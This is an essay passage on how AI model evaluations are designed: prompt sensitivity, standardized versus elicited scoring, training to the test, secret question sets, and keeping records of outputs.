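Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. If a model reliably gets the dates right with one of ten prompts, it can do the task. If all ten fail, that proves less, because an eleventh might work. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore reports the worst, typical and best accuracy across rewordings that keep the meaning. A developer checking for a dangerous ability should focus on the best score, after confirming it on new questions, while someone choosing a model to process invoices should care more about the worst.

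### The case against a fixed procedure

Standardization can keep a bad choice in use long after people have noticed the problem. For example, evaluators continued to use MMLU's letter format for models that could barely produce a meaningful letter. The usual remedy is to number each version of a procedure, as the International Network advises, and to run the old and new versions on the same models whenever something changes, so that older scores stay usable. This only works while the older models are available, which is a good reason to save their outputs.

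A fixed prompt can also make a model look weaker than it is. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues accept this for OLMES, which makes no allowance for models that can handle only one style of answer label. This is reasonable for ranking models but dangerous in a safety test. A safety evaluator can report one score with the common prompts and another after trying to get the best performance from each model. The effort has to be equal, because if a developer tries 200 prompts on its new model and one on the old model, the extra search alone can produce a jump in scores.

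Training to the test is the hardest objection to answer. Once developers know the procedure, they can prepare their models for it, and scores rise faster than ability. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Secret questions prevent models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that giving every model the same practice before the test corrects for this, but outsiders can't fine-tune a model if its developer doesn't allow it. Many skills also lack suitable practice data.

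Keeping questions secret also conflicts with releasing every question and answer. This hardly matters for questions about payment deadlines, because a program can write 2,000 new ones in seconds. If each question took a lawyer an hour to write, the evaluator might publish some and let an independent body check the rest.

Finally, no single procedure suits every purpose. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes tests of whether a model does the right thing when a request could lead to harm, rather than whether it is able to help. A prompt that pushes a model to its limits would be wrong for testing how it usually behaves. This is a good reason not to require the same prompt for every test, but evaluators could still share rules for scoring and keeping records. With the full outputs for the deadline questions, a bank could calculate what share of them a model gets right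 every time, and a researcher could look for a jump in performance.
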